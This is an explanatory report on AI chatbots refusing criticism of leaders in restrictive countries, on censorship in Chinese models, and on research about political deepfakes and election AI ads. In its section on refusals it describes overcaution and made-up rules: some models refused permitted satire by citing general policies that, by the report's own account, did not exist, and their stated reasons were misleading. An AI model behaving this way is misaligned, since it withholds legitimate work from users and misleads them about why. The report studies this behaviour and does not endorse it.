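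The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place the researchers chose four targets: a named leader, the leader's office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They sent every request five times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced an answer and the rest failed for technical reasons.

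All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. The researchers switched off the extra content filters that the cloud companies offer, so the refusals came from the models themselves. They counted evasive answers as refusals, such as a limerick that didn't criticize its target. Software sorted the answers, and its results matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research. Its model was among those with a large gap between the two groups of countries.

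### Flyers and limericks

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Each group had up to 2,000 requests, so these percentages correspond to up to about 280 and 680 refusals.

The Board's statistical analysis estimates that the odds of refusal are 8.63 times higher for restrictive countries. Odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers, so this does not mean 8.63 times as many refusals. The raw percentages give odds of 0.52 for restrictive countries and 0.16 for the others, a ratio of about 3.2. The Board's figure is larger because its analysis gives every model, country and target its own baseline and estimates the gap for a typical combination, while the raw totals include models that never refused.

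The 95% confidence interval around 8.63 runs from 2.75 to 27.10, which is very wide for a comparison of some 4,000 answers. It is wide because the researchers varied speech laws only by choosing different countries, and they chose ten. Five more requests about Xi would show more about how models treat Xi, but not about how they treat leaders of restrictive countries in general. If answers about the same country have a correlation of just 0.1, the usual formula for 400 answers per country makes the full set equivalent to 4,000 ÷ (1 + 399 × 0.1), or about 98 independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, it is equivalent to about 33.

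Chance is still an unlikely explanation. The restrictive countries had the four highest refusal rates and the sixth highest, with Taiwan fifth. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten countries into two groups of five would rank the restrictive group that high or higher. But the Board did not pick its countries at random. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive countries as "not free", so the test cannot separate the effect of laws against insulting leaders from that of authoritarian rule in general.

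The gap also depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about 45% of requests about permissive places and about 66% of those about restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast did not protect any leader, while Claude Opus 4 often refused requests about democracies too.

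For three models the Board reports how many of five flyer requests about each named leader ended in refusal.

| Leader named in the request | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister of Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
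| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | not reported | 5 | 5 |

The models' responses do not simply follow national law, as the results for Erdoğan and Lai show. Turkey has prosecuted thousands of people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about it, against an average of 47.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. The Claude models may have been reacting to the sensitivity of Taiwan's status in relations with China, but the Board did not test this.

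In both groups of countries, most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which are closer to caricature. This suggests that the prospect of people gathering in the street led to more refusals than ridicule did.

### Opinions and violence

The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups of countries. How often a model refused seemed to reflect its developer's general approach. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash declined most opinion requests, while the Grok, Llama and DeepSeek models almost never did. Gemini 3 Flash would still write a flyer against any leader.

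The answers themselves did differ: models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments, but more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against them. The reasoning that accompanied the answers helps reconcile these results. Of 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, 133 (57%) mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick's answers advised against protesting against Xi and Erdoğan, but also against supporting any of the restrictive governments on which it gave an opinion. The intervals around both differences are wide, and most of the data came from models that rarely refused.

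DeepSeek's answers about its home government were much warmer. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable opinion in all 60 of its answers about China, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of 56. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable. Grok 4 Fast was unfavourable to almost everyone. It gave favourable answers 0% of the time about Turkey, 2% about China and 3% about the United States.

The models refused 94% of requests involving violence about permissive places and 92% about restrictive ones. Refusals were so common that they left little room for a gap. Only Grok 4 Fast showed a meaningful one, refusing 89% of such requests about restrictive countries and 61% about permissive places. It also wrote the violent limericks most often, in 35% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a justification of violence in 46% of cases, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution.

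### The reasons models gave

Some refusals cited the law of the country concerned, as Gemini 3 Pro's did for the Thai king. DeepSeek-V3 refused to produce a flyer about the Saudi government on the grounds that it might break Saudi law, endanger people and interfere in a sovereign state. Other refusals gave no reason.

Some refusals cited rules that do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it could not make flyers targeting world leaders, adding, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all ten flyers requested against Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar general policy when it refused flyers about Xi and Mohammed bin Salman, although it had written every flyer about Trump, Boric and Ishiba.

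A model's explanation for a refusal is weak evidence of what caused it. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by producing likely words, and these need not match the process that led to the refusal. A mention of lèse-majesté shows that the model links the Thai king with that law, but not that anyone at Google told it to apply Thai law in Australia. The explanations still affect users, who may conclude that criticising a foreign king is illegal where they live.

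### Chinese models and Chinese politics

The Board tested ten models, two of them Chinese. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages blocked by the government. They asked nearly every model each question at least 100 times.

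When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers contained errors that suited the government. One described Liu Xiaobo, a prominent government critic who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This may have been an ordinary error caused by a lack of training data about Liu, since censorship also removes information from that data.

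Pan and Xu then tested other explanations. Models refused somewhat less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that censored Chinese training text is not the only cause. The gap between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese companies had not simply built weaker products. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 generative AI measures took effect, refused the least, though its academic origins could explain that.

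These tests are strong evidence that legal duties on Chinese companies matter, but not proof, because nobody can compare the same company with and without the law. They are less informative about leaders. Pan and Xu counted information about top leaders among the less sensitive topics because the government publishes its own account of them. A model can therefore answer a question about Xi and still repeat the official version, which a refusal rate would not show.

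### Which leaders models favour

In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues tested for such bias by having models rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). In March 2025, they tested DeepSeek and models from OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. All but DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping negatively, and DeepSeek still rated him below Macron.

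Companies' home countries and owners were poor predictors of the ratings. Mistral's model rated Macron no more favourably than the other models did, and Grok rated Zelenskyy very favourably while Elon Musk was attacking him. DeepSeek's rating of Xi rose when the researchers asked in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Its reasoning text on Xi included a note about "avoiding commentary on domestic policies", which Chang and colleagues interpret as a sign of a built-in restriction. The caution about models' explanations applies here too, but a note written before the answer is somewhat better evidence than an explanation written after a refusal.

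In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false claims. The more favourable the instruction, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as a story that Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow. But DeepSeek rejected a hostile rumour that Xi was under house arrest, however much it was told to dislike him. It also rejected a rumour about Macron's wife, so the resistance was not limited to Xi. The experiment used one hostile claim per leader, so the result could easily depend on the choice of rumour.

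### Answers in Chinese and English

American models also describe Chinese leaders more favorably in Chinese. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show one way this can happen. They searched a large public collection of Chinese web text used to train language models and found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for publication. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in the training data.

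To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, further on it. After 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 articles called China a democratic country. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

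The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in both languages. Nine human judges compared translated pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language had prompted each one. They picked the answer prompted in Chinese as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was about 50%, as expected from guessing. When another AI model judged the answers, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party gave similar results.

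The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, including Thailand and Turkey, and compared models' answers about each country in English and in that language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. This finding is only a correlation, and authoritarian countries differ from democracies in many other ways. It also relies on another AI model's judgments of the answers. At the time of publication, the team repeated its main tests of commercial models on newer versions and found the same results.

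### Four explanations and how to separate them

Training data shaped by censorship is the best-supported explanation for the warmer answers in Chinese, because the Llama 2 experiment showed that adding state-scripted text has this effect. It explains the Board's results poorly, because the Board asked in English, and the models' English opinions of restrictive governments were often harsh. A model may still have learned from English news reports that people go to prison for criticising the Thai king. Researchers could test whether the training data caused the refusals by sending the same requests to a version of an open-weight model from before its developer trained it to refuse. If that version wrote flyers about Xi as readily as flyers about Trump, the refusals must have come from the later training. The Board suspects that weak tendencies come from the data and consistent ones from later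 training.

Caution about users' safety could explain the frequent mentions of risk and the extra refusals for flyers. The Board told the model in its request that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok. The Board argues that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help in speaking out against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but no request mentioned a protest in Brisbane. A simple test would be to move the protest there, which should sharply reduce refusals based on safety. Safety cannot be the whole explanation, since protesters in Turkey face real danger and protesters in Taiwan do not face prosecution for criticising their president.

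Company policy is the most likely reason for the DeepSeek models' behaviour towards China, given companies' legal duties there and Pan and Xu's results. The Board ran the DeepSeek models on Google's servers, so any restrictions that DeepSeek trained into them still applied outside China. The evidence of such a policy is much weaker for American companies. Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers or limericks, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive countries, a difference that a deliberate rule at Google would not easily explain. Outside tests cannot show whether a company meant to protect a leader. To establish this, companies would have to publish their training guidelines and the requests they receive from governments, as the Board recommends.

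All six companies' terms also require users to obey local law. This requirement explains the gap poorly, because xAI has it too and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer. It also applies to users, and an Australian who mocks a foreign king breaks no Australian law. Researchers could test the effect of law more directly by inventing a king and a country, then telling the model in half the requests that insulting the king is a crime there. Since the model would know nothing else about the king, any difference in refusals would come from the law.

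A larger study would also need more countries, including democracies that enforce insult laws and authoritarian states that rarely appear in English news. Testing forty countries with fewer repeats each would show more about the effect of speech laws than testing ten countries with more repeats.

### Replies from the companies

The companies have said very little. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press report from the day the Board published its study, Tang (2026) got no immediate reply from several AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had not responded to questions about the Nature paper either. Four weeks later, in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Neither article mentions a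 fix.

Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher in Barcelona whom Tang interviewed, suggested that developers stop treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources, and test their models in several languages. Waight and colleagues warn that a company could hide the problem by internally translating every question into English, which would remove the difference between languages but leave the state's text in the training data. The Board wants users to get a clear notice when a law, a company rule or government pressure has affected an answer. A company could easily add this notice when it knows the cause, but it cannot label an influence it has not noticed.

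### Images and voices

None of these studies tested pictures or cloned voices, so their results may not apply to either. A chatbot that refuses to write a flyer against Xi may also decline to pass on a request for a picture of him, since in products such as ChatGPT a text model handles the request first. But image services add their own controls, as Midjourney did when it blocked Xi alone among world leaders. For voices, the bias could be reversed, since ElevenLabs' blocks are more likely to cover a US presidential candidate than the king of Cambodia.

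A fair image test would request the same caricature of each leader, such as a crowned baby, and count refusals separately from failed likenesses. Generators draw Trump well because his face appears so often in their training data. A generator asked for King Sihamoni might draw a crowned baby with a stranger's face, even if no one had decided to protect him.

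## What fabricated depictions do to viewers and voters

Election bans, labels and removal rules rest on the assumptions that people believe fabricated recordings of leaders and that some of them vote differently as a result. Researchers have tested the first assumption fairly thoroughly, though mostly with fakes that are several years old. There is much less evidence about the effect on votes.

### Whether viewers believe a fake

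*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports an autumn 2020 experiment that compared a deepfake with the same lie told in other ways. The researchers made their fakes with industry partners and a professional actor. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes the design, in which a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans viewed an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic candidates for president. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about one candidate, Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, a fake audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing false.

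The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. If the researchers split the sample evenly, each group had about 950 people, enough to detect a gap of about six percentage points but too few to detect one of two or three. The video also lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack ad did.

This result weakens the American states' argument that a forged recording is worse than an ordinary lie, because participants found a written story just as convincing. The result is still worrying, since over 40% believed a scandal that never happened, but it means a law against deepfakes alone can miss an equally convincing written lie. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation, which OpenAI stopped in 2026, that relied on writing. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 false stories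 in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them.

The same participants then watched eight news videos and tried to pick out the fakes. Those who knew most about politics did best, but they judged only about 60% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 21% of viewers recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes a mild point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation just before the election.

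Viewers seem to have judged the clips largely by whether the event was plausible. A better generator does little to make a fake resignation convincing, but it could make a small change to an ordinary speech almost impossible to notice. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) examines how far a fake can stray from what a politician would really say and still be credible. It describes evidence of how persuasive deepfakes are as scarce.

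Real footage also has a modest advantage over text. In a 2021 paper reported by MIT News, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched it than if they read about it, but that video was barely more persuasive than text.

Some later experiments sound more alarming. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports harmful effects that journalists' fact-checks reduced. In Clark and Lewandowsky's work on warnings, many viewers relied on a confession they had been told was fake. These results are compatible with those of Barari and colleagues, because a deepfake can do real harm without doing more harm than a false headline.

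Fact-checks help only if someone identifies the fake, and voters who ask a chatbot may get poor advice. Ahmed reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not identify AI-made pictures, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

### Whether fakes change votes

The fake recording of Michal Šimečka from Slovakia's 2023 election is the case people most often cite as a deepfake that decided a vote. His party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with about 18%, behind Robert Fico's Smer with about 23%. The result looked like a sudden swing because exit polls had put Šimečka's party ahead, but people answer exit polls after voting, so any effect of the recording was already in their answers. Smer had also led most opinion polls for months.

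The gap between the parties was about 150,000 votes. For the recording to explain all of it, about 75,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico, or about 150,000 of Šimečka's supporters would have had to stay at home. A clip that spread during a ban on campaign coverage could conceivably have had that effect, but the vote totals cannot show whether it did. Testing the claim would have required surveying the same voters before and after they heard the recording.

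In the 2026 US midterms, James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republicans, who paid for most of the AI ads, lost heavily up and down the ballot. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

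These results are good evidence against the idea that AI ads can rescue a struggling party, but poor evidence about smaller effects. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and a national swing against the Republicans would hide a modest benefit. Survey experiments cannot easily detect such small effects either. Reliably detecting a one-point change in vote share, which is enough to decide a close race, takes about 39,000 people in each group.

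Ads can also influence people who know they are fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that viewers who see a public figure doing something bad may keep the negative feeling afterwards. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact after the 2024 election that deepfakes had stirred partisan animosity "seemingly quite effectively". Labels and bans that cover only deceptive media do little to prevent this. But hand-drawn cartoons have always had the same effect, so it is a weak reason for a special rule on AI.

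### The liar's dividend

Politicians can also benefit from the existence of deepfakes by dismissing real recordings as AI-generated, a benefit legal scholars call the liar's dividend. In September 2025 President Trump said a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already told reporters that it showed maintenance work. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

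Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. None of the four was in office or running for it. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that people can no longer know what is true or blamed political opponents. The control group saw no reply.

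Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table gives the change in support for the politician compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Scandal | "Nobody knows what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
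| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the story and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who saw a reply falsely calling it misinformation. These replies lowered the share among supporters of both the politician's party and the other party.

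In an experiment with 2,996 people, politicians who falsely dismissed a written story about a scandal as misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. Simply denying the story may work nearly as well, since the advantage of claiming misinformation over denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians were denying scandals long before deepfakes, so the new technology may have added little to what they gain by lying. Claiming misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent.

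The weak results for video are the most reassuring finding and the one most likely to become outdated. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video hard to dismiss. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that this explanation depends on people believing what they see. That assumption was reasonable in 2021, when 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022 only 8% had not, and denying a video worked for the first time, though Schiff and colleagues warn that the timing, just after an election, could also explain that result. Today's viewers know that a phone can produce a convincing clip of a president, so a denial should sound more plausible to them.

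Barari and colleagues found that people were already using such doubts selectively in 2020. Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about the real clips than about the fakes. Half of the Republicans judged real footage of Barack Obama suggesting a post-election deal to the Russian president authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. For a real clip of Trump urging Americans to take care during the pandemic, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

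Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that AI media does harm mainly by letting people dismiss what is real, and less by duping them. Masnick, writing on Techdirt, thought that people caught behaving badly on video usually fail when they blame deepfakes. If Persily is right, the most important rules are those that help people prove a recording is genuine, which India's two-hour removal deadline makes harder.

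### Counting the fakes

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. These included parody, translated speeches and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. Of the 22 cases of campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material rather than mislead anyone.

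Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI, using a photo editor or a voice actor, for no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American charity, that found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut footage, seven times as often as AI content during the US election.

*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential race by realism and by whether they flattered or attacked their subject. Unrealistic images made up 78.3%, with 43.5% flattering and 34.8% hostile. Only 11.6%, or about eight, were both realistic and hostile, like the forged confession that most election laws target.

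Both databases record only what journalists and researchers noticed, so they would miss a fake that fooled everyone or a funny one that nobody reported. The study of Canada's 2025 election avoided part of this problem by running detection software over images from social media posts. It classified about 6% of election-related images as deepfakes, most of them harmless or unrelated to politics. Harmful ones received 0.12% of all views on X.

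American campaigns began paying for AI depictions on a large scale in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted them three times before the vote.

| Period covered | AI ads found | Spending | From the Republican side | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
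| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | Under 30% |

The first row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the second from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the third from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a final total of $187 million and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

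The true share of labelled ads is probably lower than the table suggests, because searching for disclaimers was one of the project's ways of finding ads. Many of the ads used AI harmlessly, for example to replace stock footage of a handshake, so an ad without a disclaimer is not necessarily deceptive. The project did not sort the ads by purpose, and no figure for 2026 is comparable with the 39 of 78. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. That is a clear change from the fan art of 2024, although paid ads were always likely to be more hostile than what supporters post for fun.

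### Depictions made by those in power

Most of these rules are meant to protect leaders, but leaders also make and share AI depictions. In May 2025 President Trump posted an AI image of himself as the pope, and the White House's official account shared it. The White House also posted pictures of him as a Jedi and as Superman, according to Wack and colleagues. These images flatter him but are too unrealistic to deceive anyone.

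Other posts attacked opponents. In July 2025 Trump shared an AI video of federal agents arresting Barack Obama in the Oval Office. In October he posted one in which he flies a fighter jet and dumps brown sludge on protesters. The sludge video is plainly a cartoon insult, the kind that could send a citizen to prison in Turkey if it targeted the president. The arrest video is closer to a deepfake, because the event looks realistic and Trump's administration has the power to investigate Obama. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears goes further, because she was an ordinary citizen in government custody and the picture passed for a record of her arrest.

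In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a video in which a realistic AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says "Every day gets better for us" and smiles. Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but not on camera. A small notice in the corner disclosed the use of AI.

The committee repeated the method in 2026. Reuters (2026) described an ad, labeled "AI-generated" in small type, in which an AI Talarico recites the real Talarico's years-old social media posts. The AI version also says "So true. So true." about the posts. The method is hard to regulate because the words are largely accurate but the performance is invented. Viewers learn Talarico's real opinions but get a false impression of how he expresses them.

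Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, ran an ad that altered more. It showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering a speech about God and gender. According to Axios, the speech combined real remarks, some taken out of context, and changed some of the wording. Talarico said Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate in this race". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton would have done better to use the real quotations without embellishment.

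The midterms also produced open parody. In February, during the Republican primary, Paxton published a video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted the disclaimer at the end and the faceless people in the background. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, posted six AI ads mocking Talarico, including one in which he wears a dress and sings a parody of "Favorite Things". PolitiFact described the figure in these ads as lifelike, even though the scenes were absurd. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who had signed California's ban on election deepfakes as governor, made an AI image mocking Trump's new White House ballroom. The image was consistent with the ban, which covered only realistic material.

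Indonesia is the clearest example of the imbalance. During the 2024 campaign, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoon avatars to soften his image. After he became president, police arrested a student over an AI-generated picture of him kissing his predecessor.

### Which rules bind officials

Very few rules bind an American president who posts a deepfake. The First Amendment restricts the government and does not give it a right to speak, so Congress could forbid federal agencies to publish deceptive depictions, but it has not. The nearest limit is a clause in annual spending laws that bars agencies from using public money for unauthorised propaganda. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, applied that clause to government videos made to look like independent news reports.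 This precedent is a poor fit for a picture on the White House's own account, because the picture's source is not hidden.

The people depicted would also struggle to sue. When federal employees are sued over acts within their jobs, the government normally takes their place as defendant. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main route for claims against the US government over wrongful acts, excludes libel and slander. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a president is immune from damages claims over official acts. The Hatch Act, which restricts electioneering by federal employees, exempts the president and vice president.

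Parties and candidates have no such immunity, but the rules that apply to them are patchy. No federal law regulates the use of AI in political advertising, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). Paxton had released his crayon ad by early September, outside the 30-day window in Texas law. Prosecutors could have considered it if he was still publishing it in October, but they would have had to prove that he intended to deceive. Federal law also bars television stations from censoring a candidate's own ads, so a station must show one even if it considers it false, but it can refuse ads from outside groups such as Citizens for Sanity.

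Labelling rules can lead to disputes over what counts as satire. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor, saying it lacked the required label. According to Axios, the Republican candidate called the ad satire, which the state's law exempts. Jackson (2026) reported in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that the rules in Michigan and other states may not change what voters see.

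Other countries restrict those in power more. In the EU, a ministry that posted something like the Levy Armstrong picture without a notice would break the law. South Korea's 90-day ban applies to the ruling party as much as to its opponents, and a Brazilian candidate can lose office. Insult laws restrict leaders least, because they give special protection only to the ruler. In Turkey, a president who shared a degrading picture of an opponent would at most commit the ordinary offence of insult, which carries a lighter sentence than article 299.

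These differences matter more than they did in 2024, when most of the AI material was fan art and memes. A rule that covers anonymous users but exempts presidents and campaign committees now leaves out the creators with the largest audiences and budgets.

### Overstated, or overtaken by better fakes?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people seek out false stories that fit what they already believe. Additional fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same partisans, and more realistic ones add little, because a crude fake already satisfies someone who wants to believe it. They also point out that commentators have repeatedly predicted floods of AI misinformation that did not arrive, including after OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Concern about faked images is older than computers. In 1912 a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without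 the subject's consent, but it failed in the Senate.

The opposing view is that the studies describe outdated technology. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) warned of a growing danger to the midterms, after a 2024 race that was supposed to be the first AI election. Barari and colleagues needed industry partners and an actor to make their deepfakes in 2020, but ordinary users can now get a matching face and voice from one request. Cost matters more for a thousand versions aimed at different groups than for a single fake. A thousand hand-made fakes at $300 each cost $300,000, while a thousand at $1 each, the cost PolitiFact reported for the fake Biden robocall, cost $1,000.

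Better generators have probably made the finding that viewers can spot some fakes out of date, and they may have made it easier to dismiss real video as fake. They have had less effect on the finding that people judge a clip by whether it fits what they already think, since that does not depend on picture quality. On votes, the evidence favours the sceptics for now, because there was no sign that AI ads worked in the first election with heavy spending on them. But those were mostly expensive, public attack ads, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a small, plausible change to a real speech that reaches voters on the last evening.

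Researchers could help settle the dispute by repeating the Warren experiment with current generators and larger groups. If the video now deceives many more people than the same story in text, the central finding of 2020 is out of date. They could also repeat the video half of the liar's dividend experiments, which ended in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

To measure the effect on votes, a campaign could show an AI attack ad in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary ad with the same script in others, then compare the results. Campaigns rarely publish such tests, so a legislature that wanted the answer might have to require it. Platforms could give researchers a random sample of political videos with view counts, which would show how often people see deceptive fakes rather than how often journalists find them. To measure the effect of a forgery released late in a campaign, pollsters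 would need to recruit a panel of voters before it appears and question them again within hours of its release. In Slovakia, nobody could have organised this once the recording was out.
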